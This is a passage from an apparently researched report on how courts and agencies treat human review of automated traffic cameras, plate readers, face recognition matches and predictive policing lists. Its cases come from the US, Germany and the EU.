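The city disputed this use of the audit. The Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014) called it "an inconclusive report" and noted that the city had taken the cameras offline and refunded drivers. The 10 percent figure is an auditor's estimate that no court has adopted. But if it is roughly right, an officer who approved 1,200 tickets in a day approved about 120 wrong ones. The number a slower officer would have caught depends on how many errors were visible, as Doty's was, and how many were false radar readings that looked like ordinary speeding.

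Baltimore brought speed cameras back in 2017 with a new vendor, ATS. The company added a manual review of the first batch of violations as a quality check, but someone submitted the file twice and 962 people received duplicate tickets, according to the Associated Press' *New speed camera vendor issues $39K in duplicate tickets in Baltimore* (2017). Each duplicate would have looked correct to a reviewer who saw it on its own.

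### New York's bus cameras

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) uses AI cameras from Hayden AI on its buses to detect cars blocking bus lanes and stops. The system mistakenly ticketed about 3,800 cars, nearly 900 of them legally parked, according to Motor1's *AI Cameras Mistakenly Issued 3,800 Parking Tickets*. Most of the others, about 3,000, were fined during what should have been a 60-day warning period, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025).

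The city's Department of Transportation was responsible for the human review. It told NBC New York that a person reviews every violation from the city's automated cameras, which produce more than 40,000 a day. It would not disclose how many reviewers it has or explain how they missed the errors. At Baltimore's rate of 1,200 violations per reviewer per day, the department would need 34 reviewers, or more than 80 if they spent a minute on each violation.

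The MTA did explain what went wrong before the review, saying that the cameras were not properly programmed for their routes. Hayden called this "a configuration issue" that had nothing to do with the AI. The distinction matters less to the drivers, since the system fined them either way. The MTA has voided the tickets and refunded those who paid.

Reviewers probably approved the two groups of tickets for different reasons. A photograph of a car blocking a bus lane during the warning period would show a real violation, and reviewers would need the route's start date to know that no fine was due. If they weren't shown that date, even a careful reviewer would have approved the ticket. A simple software rule that blocks fines on a route until its start date would catch this error more reliably than a person.

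The tickets to legally parked cars are harder to excuse. One driver, Cuji, told NBC New York that the picture showed the car outside the bus lane. If so, a reviewer had the evidence to reject the ticket and either did not look closely or trusted the system's label, which would be automation bias. The department's silence makes it impossible to tell which. This account relies on news reports and the agencies' statements because none of the coverage describes a court ruling on the review. The program has kept growing and covered 62 routes by June 2026, according to the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, June 12* (2026).

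### Stop signs in Virginia

In April 2026 Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, signed a law that allows police to use AI cameras to enforce stop signs and crosswalks, WTVR (2026) reported. They may use the cameras in school crossing zones and highway work zones, and the penalty is at most $100.

Obvio, a company preparing to supply the cameras, says that its AI identifies a violation and uploads a 30-second clip, and that an officer must approve the citation before it goes out, according to Kurrant's *Virginia Authorizes AI Stop Sign Cameras for Local Governments*. An officer who watched each clip in full could review at most 960 in an eight-hour shift, fewer than Baltimore's 1,200. Hawkins (2026) noted in *Virginia's New AI Traffic Cameras Are Already Frustrating Local Residents* that the company did not share the exact procedure. The complaints about mistaken tickets in that article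 predate the law's start in July, so they are not evidence of how the stop sign cameras perform.

The Code of Virginia's *Use of photo speed monitoring devices, pedestrian crossing violation monitoring systems* requires someone to sign a sworn certificate "based upon inspection" of the images. The certificate then counts as proof of the violation unless the driver rebuts it. An officer who signed without opening the clip would be swearing falsely to having inspected it. The statute does not specify how long or how closely the officer must look, but a reviewer can at least see on video whether a car stopped.

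Virginia also removes the incentive that worried the Iowa court, by requiring vendors' pay to reflect the value of their goods and services rather than the number of violations paid. Officers' reviews will be harder to check afterwards. Police must report failed prosecutions and dismissed summonses each year but need not report how many clips officers rejected, and the images must be destroyed within weeks unless a summons follows.

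The statute is also inconsistent about who may sign the certificate. Until July 1, 2027, one subsection allows a trained technician employed by the locality to sign, while another allows only current and retired police officers. On that date the two subsections swap rules, so they still conflict. This looks like a drafting mistake, but it could matter in court, because the Code of Virginia requires judges to dismiss any summons that does not comply with the section. If a technician signed the certificate, the driver would have a plausible argument for dismissal, even if the technician had watched the whole clip and the car had plainly run the stop sign.

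## Automatic traffic fines in Germany, France and the Netherlands

In November 2019 the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court upheld a driver's acquittal over a €10 speeding fine in the German state of Hesse because the person operating the radar worked for a private company. The trial court had found that the car was doing 56 kilometers per hour where the limit was 50, and neither court found the reading wrong. The appeal decision, 2 Ss-OWi 942/19, is reprinted in *Verkehrsjurist* (2019), the law journal of the German motoring club ACE. It relied on German public law about who may exercise the state's power. Drivers in Florida and Iowa had raised a similar question about camera vendors, but the Frankfurt court gave a much stricter answer.

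### A radar operator on loan

Two municipalities with a joint traffic enforcement operation rented a calibrated measuring device from a private firm. They also hired the device's operator from a company, which by 2018 charged €23.58 an hour, more than twice the fine. The head of the district administration had appointed the operator an auxiliary police officer, and the company handed over the certificate of appointment.

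The court called the monitoring of moving traffic a core task of the state. It reasoned that the power to fine people follows from the state's monopoly on force, and that only public officials who owe the state a duty of loyalty may impose fines. A public body can delegate such a power only under a statute that specifies what it is delegating, why, how, and who will supervise the result, and no such statute existed for traffic enforcement. The court added that some functions, including policing, are so central that the state cannot delegate them at all.

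The municipalities argued in effect that the operator had become a member of their staff, through either temporary agency work or appointment as an auxiliary officer. The court rejected both arguments. The law on temporary agency work deals with private business, and a temporary worker remains the agency's employee even when someone else gives the orders. The appointment was void because Hesse's police act lets an authority appoint its own staff, and the operator worked for neither the municipality nor the district.

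The Frankfurt court's objections concerned legitimacy and had little to do with accuracy. It held that citizens are entitled to have the state use its power on its own responsibility and justify that use before a court. A well-trained agency worker can set up a radar as competently as a municipal employee. The company also lacked the per-fine incentive that troubled the Iowa judges in *Behm*, because it charged by the hour.

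The prosecutors had appealed to find out whether courts could still use evidence gathered in this way. The court said the question did not arise, because the municipalities should never have gathered the evidence. On this reasoning, an official could not have made the fine valid by carefully examining the photograph later. In Florida, by contrast, the vendor's earlier work was acceptable because an officer made the final decision.

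The decision ended only one driver's case, but the court declared that all traffic monitoring by the two municipalities since at least March 23, 2017 was unlawful. It thought the same was probably true of two other towns where the operator had worked. Drivers there with open cases therefore had a strong defense, whatever their speed.

### What the paperwork concealed

The operator signed a measurement record, which together with the device's data file is the main proof that someone set up the equipment correctly. According to the record, the device was on loan, the person taking the measurement was an auxiliary police officer, another such officer would evaluate the data, and a town employed both officers. The record did not show that a company had lent the operator too.

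The trial judge concluded that the mayor responsible had deliberately misled drivers and the courts, and the higher court saw no reason to disagree. It accepted that the operator had acted in good faith. Because of the omission, a defense lawyer who read the file would have had no reason to ask who employed the operator, and the central office that issued the fine could not have known.

The finding of deliberate deception is open to some doubt. The court said that its 2017 decision, which barred private parties from independently monitoring moving traffic, had made the law unmistakable. But Hesse's interior minister, Peter Beuth, quoted that decision differently in reply to a parliamentary question from Rahn (2020), in *Überwachung von Parkverstößen durch private Dienstleister*. According to Beuth, the decision allowed delegation to private persons under special conditions and, as a rule,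 only under the law on agency work. A mayor could have read that as permission to borrow staff, though this would not explain why the record listed the radar as borrowed but omitted its operator, who was also borrowed.

A worse case reached the same court two months later. An officer had signed blank measurement records, and a private contractor took the measurements and filled them in. In decision 2 Ss 40/19 of January 2, 2020, summarized in ACE's *Verkehrsjurist* (2020), the court held that the officer had committed false certification in public office and that the contractor had aided the crime. It reasoned that the record is more than an internal note because it serves as proof, for and against everyone, that the device was properly set up and operated.

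Signing a blank form in advance is an especially clear case of nominal review, because the officer cannot have examined evidence that does not yet exist. An officer who clicks "accept" after nine seconds may at least have looked at the photograph.

### Parking attendants in police uniform

The day after the blank-forms decision, the court extended its reasoning to parking enforcement in decision 2 Ss-OWi 963/18. The city of Frankfurt had used agency workers, paid by the hour, to look for parking violations. At the city's request, a regional authority had appointed them auxiliary police officers, and they wore the uniform.

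Parking was a harder case for the court because people can see that a car is badly parked without using radar. The judges also recognized that parking rules protect life and health less directly than speed limits do and largely organize shared space. They still held that finding and punishing parking violations is an official task, which private workers could perform only if a statute allowed it. They found no such permission in Hesse's police act.

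The court again objected that the public had been misled. According to ACE's summary, the court held that a city commits an offense when it puts a private contractor in police uniform to create a "deceptive appearance" of legality. That is a harsh description of what Frankfurt did. Beuth acknowledged in the reply to Rahn that the interior ministry had considered the practice lawful and had told municipalities so when they asked.

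The ministry quickly ordered regional authorities to stop using agency workers for parking enforcement, revoke their appointments and drop all proceedings that rested on their findings. A ministry survey on January 20, 2020 listed more than 40 municipalities that had used such workers and 210 employment relationships. The figure of 210 overstates the number of people, because some worked for several municipalities and some contracts had already ended. In his reply, Beuth did not mention refunds for drivers who had already paid.

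Frankfurt had to replace the workers with its own employees. In *Stellen Verkehrsüberwachung*, a question to the city government, the councillor Nagel (2023) noted that the city had created new posts after the ruling and asked how many were still vacant.

The ruling would probably also affect scan cars, which drive past parked vehicles and photograph their plates. If a company's employee may not record a violation on foot, the same employee presumably may not record one from a scan car. A city could rent the equipment, which the court did not object to, but its own staff would have to operate it.

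### Bavaria allows borrowed staff

The Supreme Regional Court in neighboring Bavaria has treated agency workers as municipal staff since the 1990s if they work on the municipality's premises, belong to its organization and follow its instructions. It confirmed this for moving traffic on October 29, 2019, eight days before the Frankfurt court rejected the same argument. Both courts distinguish officials from private contractors, but they disagree about how to classify agency workers.

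The Bavarian test depends on who controls the work, while the Frankfurt test depends on who employs the worker. Control seems the better guide to whether a municipality is making its own decisions. Employment is easier to prove, though, since a driver can ask for an employment contract but would find it much harder to learn who gave the orders on a given day. The Hesse cases also show how easily paperwork can create an appearance of control.

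### Hesse's rules since the rulings

Polizei Hessen's *Verkehrsüberwachung durch örtliche Ordnungsbehörden und Polizeibehörden* (2025) contains the state's current instructions to local authorities. Private companies may supply measuring devices, but their pay may not depend on the results. Only qualified auxiliary police officers may operate the devices. Municipal staff must evaluate the measurements and decide whether and how to prosecute. They may not own or work for a traffic enforcement company.

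The instructions also forbid vendors from sorting the data beforehand, even to remove cases with unusable evidence. The vendors' sorting in Aventura and Cedar Rapids would break this rule. The ban ensures that officials rather than a company decide who avoids a fine, but officials must also look through the unusable images.

Mobile radars get the closest human attention. A responsible official must stay at the site for the whole measurement, even if the device is approved to run unattended. The official can check the setup and must record whether the speed limit signs are visible. An officer looking at a photograph afterwards can't check either. The requirement doesn't apply to fixed cameras, and radar trailers can also operate with nobody present.

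Radar operators must take a course in traffic law, repeat it every four years and complete training on the particular device. When auxiliary officers do the work, the authority must attach a certificate to the measurement record confirming that only people who meet the staffing rules took part in the measurement and evaluation. The certificate provides evidence of who did the work, which fills the gap that the borrowed operator exposed, but it cannot establish how long anyone looked at the image.

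In Hesse, unlike in Chicago, the authority's reviewers must also identify the driver. The authority first gives the person concerned a chance to respond. If that doesn't settle the matter, staff can compare the camera's picture with the photograph in the identity card or passport register. A mismatch can show that the owner was not driving, which may stop a fine even when the plate and speed are correct.

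### Which EU rules cover a traffic fine

The Frankfurt court threw out these fines because of the legal status of the people who took the measurements, not because the fines were solely automated decisions. To rely on the EU's ban on such decisions, a driver would first have to know whether the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive applies. The nearest guidance is the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2021 judgment in *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (C-439/19).

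Latvia let anyone who knew a driver's national identification number find out how many penalty points the driver had. A driver known as B complained that this violated the right to private life. The CJEU ruled against Latvia because nobody had established that the disclosure was necessary for road safety, according to the court's press release *EU data protection law precludes Latvian legislation* (2021).

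To reach that result, the Court had to decide whether the points concerned "offences" under Article 10 of the GDPR, which gives extra protection to data about crimes. Latvia classified traffic violations as administrative. The Court held that this label was not decisive, because otherwise the same data would have stronger protection in some member states than in others. It applied three criteria: how national law classifies the offense, what kind of offense it is, and how severe the penalty can be.

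On the second criterion, the Court said that fines and penalty points are meant to punish as well as deter, whereas a measure that only repairs damage is not criminal. On severity, it noted that drivers receive points only for violations of a certain seriousness, usually on top of another penalty, and that enough points can lead to a driving ban. It also cited the European Court of Human Rights, which has generally treated traffic offenses as criminal even where a state has formally decriminalized them. The Court concluded that traffic offenses that can lead to penalty points are criminal offenses under Article 10.

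The GDPR, rather than the Law Enforcement Directive, applied to disclosure from the Latvian register because the Court did not regard the road safety agency as a "competent authority" fighting crime when it published the data. An office that detects a speeding car and fines the driver probably does come under the Directive. The Court supported its reading of "criminal offence" by pointing out that the term has an independent EU meaning in the Directive too, but it did not rule on which instrument covers the issuing of a fine.

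German practice fits this reading. In its privacy notice for parking fines, the city of Munich cites sections 55 and following of the Federal Data Protection Act as limits on drivers' rights to see, correct or delete their data. Those sections belong to the part of the Act that puts the Directive into German law.

Small fines are a less certain case, because the Court's conclusion covers only offenses that can bring points. Parking tickets usually bring no points, and neither did a German fine of €10. Drivers in France lose points for most speeding offenses, so those offenses fit the Court's wording. Dutch law handles most minor traffic violations as administrative matters and has no general points system, so a Dutch driver would have to rely on the Court's broader reasoning about punishment. That argument looks strong, since a speeding fine punishes the driver with or without points.

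If the Directive applies to a fully automated fine, the authority that handles the driver's data must provide the human intervention the Directive requires. An appeal to a court might not be enough, because a judge is not part of that authority. The driver in Hesse got a human decision by objecting to the fine, but a judge made it, and only after the central fines office had relied on a record that concealed who had operated the radar.

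## Acting on a computer match: San Francisco and Detroit

A driver who objects to a mailed fine can usually get a human decision before losing more than a little money. When police stop or arrest someone because of a mistaken computer match, the worst harm happens before anyone reviews the match, so a person has to check it before police act. American courts judge that check by the Fourth Amendment's standards, which are reasonable suspicion for a stop and probable cause for an arrest.

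### One misread digit

On the night of March 30, 2009, Denise Green drove her burgundy Lexus along Mission Street in San Francisco and passed a police car with an automatic license plate reader, which photographs plates and checks them against a list of wanted ones. The reader misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750 and reported a match, according to the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014).

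San Francisco's police knew that the reader made such mistakes, and they trained officers to check each hit in two steps before a stop. An officer had to compare the reader's result with the plate, then confirm that the number was on the wanted list. Officer Alberto Esparza, in the camera car, could not make out the blurry photograph or the plate itself, and he and his partner already had a suspect in custody. He radioed the number and described a dark Lexus. The dispatcher replied that 5SOW750 was wanted and belonged to a gray GMC truck, which completed the second step for a number the reader had misread.

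Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the exchange, saw Green's car and recognized the first three characters of the plate. He followed the car and at one point stopped behind it at a red light with a clear view of the plate, but did not read the other four characters. When backup arrived, at least four officers drew their guns. Kim had Green kneel and handcuffed her. Officers searched her and the car before Kim ran the full plate and learned that nobody had reported it stolen. Green estimated that the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes.

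### Why the case went to a jury

Green sued. The trial judge ruled for the police without a trial, reasoning that Kim had made an honest and reasonable mistake in assuming Esparza had checked the plate. The Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling in 2014.

The court accepted that an unconfirmed hit was not enough for reasonable suspicion. The city had not contested the point, and the court based it on the evidence about this particular system, so the ruling is narrower than the EFF, a digital rights group, suggested when it said the court had put police everywhere "on notice". A police force with a more accurate reader could argue that its hits are reliable enough to justify a stop without being checked, since reasonable suspicion is a low standard. The opinion gives no error rate for San Francisco's reader and describes its mistakes as occasional in one passage and frequent in another.

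The parties disputed whether Kim could assume that Esparza had checked the plate, when in fact nobody had. An officer may generally rely on a colleague's report if it is reasonable to do so. If Esparza had looked at the plate and misread it, Kim would have been entitled to trust him. But Esparza never said that he had looked, and the department had no policy on whether the officer in the camera car or the one making the stop was responsible for checking. The court held that a jury could find it unreasonable for Kim to treat Esparza's silence as confirmation. Kim had testified that officers normally double-check a hit where practicable.

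Kim also knew that the wanted plate belonged to a gray truck. The city answered that thieves put stolen plates on other cars. That is a sensible suspicion, but a misread plate produces the same mismatch, and Kim could have found out which had happened by reading four more characters.

The rule about trusting colleagues protects an officer who relies on someone else's careless check better than one who relies on no check at all. A department could respond by having someone say "confirmed" over the radio every time, but that would help drivers only if that person had actually checked the match.

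A jury also had to decide whether the guns and handcuffs had turned the stop into an arrest, and whether the force was excessive. Police may normally use such tactics in a brief stop only in special circumstances, such as when a suspect resists or may be armed, and Green had done nothing to suggest either. The court refused at that stage to give Kim qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established.

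The Ninth Circuit did not rule the stop unlawful, and it denied Green's request to rule in her favor without a trial. It also left open which officer must check the plate and what police should do when nobody can see it. The Supreme Court's later decision in *Glover* doesn't settle these questions, because the deputy there had the right plate and the dispute was about who was driving.

The plate-reader rulings of October 2026 concern whether police need a warrant to use the cameras' records to track where people drive, not how an officer must check a hit before a stop.

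### The arrest of Robert Williams

Kim could have caught the plate reader's mistake by looking at the car in front of him. A face match is harder to check because nobody can confirm it just by looking at the suspect's face.

Detroit police were looking for a man seen on a Shinola watch store's security video during a 2018 theft. Face recognition software wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driver's license photo as a likely match, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The state police ran the search and sent the result to Detroit police as a lead. Detroit police showed a photo lineup to a security contractor who had watched the store's video but had not witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams. A detective used the match and the lineup to get a warrant, and police arrested Williams in January 2020.

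The contractor who viewed the lineup could compare Williams only with the video that the software's image had come from, so the lineup repeated the software's comparison and could not test it. Nobody appears to have found evidence that Williams had been near the store. The magistrate who signed the warrant had to rely on the detective's application. According to the lawsuit described in the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, that application misled the court by leaving out information. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that represented Williams, also alleged that Detroit had no face recognition policy at the time and had not trained its officers in the risks.

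### What Detroit agreed to in 2024

Detroit settled in June 2024, agreeing to pay $300,000 and adopt new police rules. The rules are part of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

The most important rule is that police may not arrest someone, or request an arrest warrant, based only on a face match or on a match plus a lineup. They need "additional independent reliable evidence", such as DNA or phone data. The rules also give eyewitness testimony as an example, so someone still has to judge whether a witness adds anything to the match. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each lead, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest or warrant request in writing. Police may run a search only for certain violent crimes and home invasions, which would rule out searches for shoplifting suspects.

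Officers must attach a report on the match to the warrant request. The report has to include the image they searched with, any changes they made to it, and anything that makes it less reliable, such as poor light. It must also say how many other photos of the same person are in the database. If the database holds ten photos of someone and the software picked out only one, the resemblance may be a quirk of that photo.

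The approval form has boxes for "approved" and "denied", with space for a signature and date. The forms could therefore show how often commanders refuse an arrest. Similar rejection figures helped the Florida courts assess camera programs. But the department's weekly reports to the Board of Police Commissioners only have to cover searches and leads, so the refusals may never become public.

Philip Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, said that putting a face match in a lineup amounts to using a computer "to create a rigged lineup", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The software finds people who resemble the suspect, and a witness will tend to pick whoever looks most like the suspect. Under the settlement, a supervisor must first confirm there is reliable evidence against the person apart from the match. Only a witness who saw the suspect in person may take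 part, which would have excluded the contractor who picked Williams. An officer who doesn't know which photo shows the suspect must present the photos one at a time, and none of them may come from a face recognition search. The witness must state how confident they are in the identification, and police must record the procedure if possible.

Detroit also agreed to train officers every year on both sets of rules. Detectives in units that use face recognition had to learn how a search works, what makes an image unreliable, and that studies have found the technology less accurate for people with darker skin.

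The department had 180 days to audit arrests and warrants that followed a face match between February 2017 and August 2023. Where it found no independent evidence, it had to tell the prosecutor. The ACLU (2024) pointed out in its summary that prosecutors might then pass the information to defense lawyers. The settlement does not require the police to tell the people they arrested.

These rules are detailed, but they are not a precedent. The city admitted no liability, and the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the arrest had violated the Fourth Amendment. A ruling by an appeals court would have bound the lower courts in its region and put officers there on notice. The settlement binds only the parties, who have until June 2028 to ask the judge to enforce it. It gives no rights to people arrested in other cities. Washington State, by contrast, has defined meaningful human review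 in a statute.

### Porcha Woodruff and the duty to investigate

Detroit police made another wrongful arrest before the settlement, and this one did lead to a ruling. The facts come from the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

In January 2023 a man reported an armed carjacking and told police about a woman who seemed to have helped the robber. Officer LaShauntia Oliver found the woman on gas station video and requested a face recognition search. The image was not high-definition, and a hat hid the woman's hairline and eyebrows. The software returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Porcha Woodruff from among them, and an analyst and a manager approved the choice. The next day the victim picked Woodruff from a photo lineup that used her eight-year-old mug shot. Oliver requested a warrant, which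 a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved.

Eight people had now accepted the identification, and apparently none of them had seen Woodruff in person. Police also had another lead. A man they had caught driving the stolen car had looked at a picture of the woman, called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends.

When Oliver saw Woodruff at the detention center on February 16, she realized immediately that police had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant. By her own account, Oliver called a superior, tried to reach the prosecutor and told the magistrate about the mistake. But she believed she could not disregard a valid warrant, and the magistrate told her that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss it. Oliver did what a reviewer should do, but too late to stop the arrest. Police released Woodruff that evening, and the charges remained until March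 7.

Woodruff sued, and Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver in August 2025. The parties had already agreed to drop the city from the case. An officer who makes or causes an arrest under a valid warrant is generally not liable for false arrest. To win, Woodruff had to show that Oliver obtained the warrant by deliberately or recklessly making a false statement or omission that mattered to probable cause.

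Woodruff argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy found that she had cited no applicable law requiring an officer who knew of no evidence of innocence to investigate further. Courts have some reason to be cautious about requiring more investigation, since probable cause is well short of proof and police can't test every possible defense before an arrest. But the rule favors officers who know less, because an officer who never visits a suspect cannot deliberately leave out what the visit would have revealed.

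Woodruff's criminal record mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm, but Oliver had seen none on the woman in the video. Levy thought that leaving this out of the warrant request may have been negligent but was not reckless, and that it did not undermine probable cause because the tattoo could have been small, faded or out of view. The tattoo was a large rose, but the record did not describe it, so Oliver could not have known that without checking further.

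Levy did not decide whether the face match had undermined probable cause. The ACLU, an outside party, had argued that it did, but Woodruff's lawyer told the court that Woodruff was not adopting the argument. Levy found parts of it compelling, including the point that a lineup is unlikely to correct a false match. She also noted the lack of evidence on how the investigator had reduced 73 candidates to one. Two colleagues had approved the result, but the court could not tell what they had checked, so there is reason to doubt that the extra signatures required by the settlement will achieve much by themselves. The settlement's ban on arrests based only on a match and a lineup would have been more useful to Woodruff.

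Levy thought that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity even if the face match had made the warrant invalid, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned her. Settlements like Williams's do little to create such precedent. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

### A match with nothing behind it

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match. Alain Vizcay Osorio had been jailed on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by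 AI". He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage.

According to Uniting Now's *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that the software suggested two men, Osorio and someone with a Facebook profile. Kilmer allegedly chose Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and made no further checks, although his department's policy treated a match only as a lead. If this is true, a person made the choice, but had only the software's suggestions to base it on. In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, summarizes the ruling as meaning that a detective cannot leave the judgment about probable cause to software.

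The decision is compatible with Levy's because Oliver had a victim's identification as well as the match, while Kilmer allegedly had only the match. Meredith also ruled at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Osorio still has to prove them. Meredith's decision is a trial court ruling, so it doesn't bind other judges.

More cases are coming. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. The man in the headline, Robert Dillon, alleges in his *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that police in Florida let a face match "stand in for an investigation".

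### What the judge who signs the warrant must know

In Cleveland, detectives did much more of their own work but did not tell the judge about the face match. They were investigating a murder that street cameras had recorded. According to *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio appeals court opinion (Calabrese, 2025), they followed the gunman on video to the area around an apartment building. Six days later they saw a man there with the same build, hairstyle, clothing and walk. They sent pictures of him from a store's camera to a regional intelligence center, which used Clearview AI's face recognition software and returned the name Qeyeon Tolbert. The detectives compared the pictures with other photos of Tolbert and learned that his parole address was an apartment in the building.

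The warrant application said only that the center had provided "an identification". It did not mention face recognition or the center's warning that the result was merely a lead. The warning also prohibited using the results in any court filing, which may help explain the omission. Detroit's rule is better because an officer there must give the report and its warnings to whoever considers the warrant request.

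The trial judge threw out everything police had found in the apartment, including a gun, and compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant. The appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2025 because the trial judge had not decided whether the application contained false statements or misleading omissions. It sent the case back for that decision.

The prosecution's best argument is that the detectives had focused on the building before they had a name. If a court ignored the match, it would still have the video and the detectives' sighting of a similar man going in and out of the apartment. Tolbert's lawyers replied that on the night of the shooting, the cameras showed the suspect entering and leaving a different building on the street. Comparing more photos of Tolbert was also a weaker check than following the gunman on video, because it tested only whether the two men looked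 alike.

The state appealed again in 2026, and the ACLU and other groups filed an *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) supporting Tolbert. Hoodline (2026) reported that, as of June, the appeals court had not ruled on whether police must tell a judge that software helped them identify a suspect.

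## Police risk scores for individuals: Pasco County and Spain's VioGén

Some police forces use software to estimate who is likely to commit a crime or suffer one, whereas plate readers and face searches connect someone to a crime that police already know about. The sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, used such estimates to decide which residents to watch. Spain's police use them to decide how much protection to give women who report abuse by a partner.

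### Pasco County's list

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County in 2011 and set up an "intelligence-led policing" program meant to prevent crime. The Tampa Bay Times reported that an algorithm used criminal histories and social networks to identify people who might break the law. According to the newspaper's investigation, *Targeted*, the resulting lists were based on arrest histories, unspecified intelligence and "arbitrary decisions by police analysts". The sheriff's office acknowledged using only one of the three, presumably the arrest histories, and disputed the newspaper's whole account of how it used the list, according to Florida Politics' *Pasco Sheriff's Office pushes back against allegations of harassment, targeting*.

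The office also looked for future offenders among students. It noted in its manual that deputies could use records from the school district and the state's child welfare department, the Tampa Bay Times found. The district's records covered every student's grades, attendance and behavior.

Deputies repeatedly visited people the office had designated "prolific offenders", sometimes in the middle of the night and often without evidence of a specific crime. Body camera footage supported complaints that deputies used trivial code violations to retaliate against their targets, according to Reason's *Pasco County sheriff will end predictive policing program to settle lawsuit* (2024). Former deputies told the Tampa Bay Times that they had orders to make these people's lives miserable. The Institute for Justice (2025), the law firm that later sued the sheriff, quoted a deputy's email in which the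 stated aim was to "get them to move away or go to prison". It also described a performance review in which a deputy boasted of giving one mother so many citations that her landlord evicted her.

In 2022, a spokeswoman for the sheriff's office said that the program tried to connect past offenders with help and had reduced crime, and that the office would not apologize for it.

Humans were involved at every step of Pasco's program. Analysts helped decide who went on the list, supervisors gave the orders, and deputies visited homes and wrote tickets. A more careful review of the list might have spared some families, but it would not have changed what deputies did to the rest. Deputies also had no obvious way to discover that the list was wrong. Finding a supposed future offender quietly at home does not disprove the prediction, so the visits could continue indefinitely.

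### Taylor v. Nocco

Four residents sued the sheriff in federal court in 2021. Dalanea Taylor was on the list, and the other three were parents of children on it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*, they claimed violations of the Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments and of the First, which protects family relationships as a form of association. None of these claims depended on whether a human had checked the score.

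Judge Steven Merryday refused to dismiss the suit in August 2021. The court later found that the sheriff's policing philosophy and written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, meaning in every application, but left for trial whether they were unconstitutional as applied to the four plaintiffs. The plaintiffs' case was difficult partly because police, like anyone else, may walk up to a front door and knock without suspecting anybody of a crime, which makes a policy of visiting people easier to defend than a policy of stopping them.

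The sheriff's office announced in court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list, and the two sides settled in December 2024, just before a three-week trial. Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, a statement from the Institute for Justice, wrote that the sheriff had admitted repeated constitutional violations. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), which the Institute for Justice published, is more guarded. In it, the parties state that:

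- deputies' checks at the plaintiffs' homes, including visits at night, went beyond the permission to knock that officers share with the public;
- the checks "directly and substantially interfered" with the plaintiffs' family relationships;
- the checks interfered with their liberty.

The first statement is close to an admission of a Fourth Amendment violation, because an officer who goes beyond that permission without a warrant has usually carried out an unlawful search. The other two are weaker admissions, since the government can sometimes justify interfering with family life or liberty. The agreement also says that "the Sheriff denies liability" and describes itself as a compromise of disputed claims.

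A sheriffs' insurance fund paid the plaintiffs $105,000, and the plaintiffs had to cover their own legal costs. The sheriff promised not to return to a substantially similar process of designating prolific offenders and repeatedly visiting them or their families without suspicion. The court kept the power to enforce that promise. But the promise mentions the list and the visits together, so the sheriff could argue that using a list only to plan patrols would not break it. Like Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, the agreement sets no precedent for other police forces.

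### What the judges said in Curry

Federal appeals judges argued at length about predictive policing in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Curry* (2020), but the case concerned predictions about places rather than individuals. The Fourth Circuit covers Virginia and four nearby states, so its rulings do not bind courts in Florida.

One night in September 2017, four officers were patrolling Creighton Court, a public housing complex in Richmond, Virginia. Their department had sent them there because the area had seen six shootings and two homicides in three months. They heard gunfire, reached a field behind some apartments about 35 seconds later and ordered several men who were walking away to stop. One of them, Billy Curry, resisted a search, and the officers found a revolver. Prosecutors conceded that the officers had no reason to suspect Curry in particular but argued that the emergency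 made the stop reasonable.

The court rejected that argument by nine votes to six and upheld an order excluding the gun from evidence. Judge Floyd wrote for the majority that an emergency may justify stops without individual suspicion when officers can target them narrowly, using specific information about a known crime and a controlled area. The officers in Richmond had neither a description of the shooter nor a clear boundary around the scene. The majority also refused to give the area's recent shootings special weight, because doing so would weaken residents' rights based on where they lived.

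The judges gave their views on predictive policing in separate opinions, which are not binding. Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, credited Richmond's use of crime data with getting officers to the scene quickly and called the ruling "a gut-punch to predictive policing". Chief Judge Gregory replied that police could still use data to decide where to patrol, but that the Constitution limits what they do to people once they arrive. Judge Thacker, joined by Judge Keenan, called predictive policing "little more than racial profiling writ large". Judge Wynn warned that patrols produce more data about the places police already watch, and that this data can seem to confirm the original forecast.

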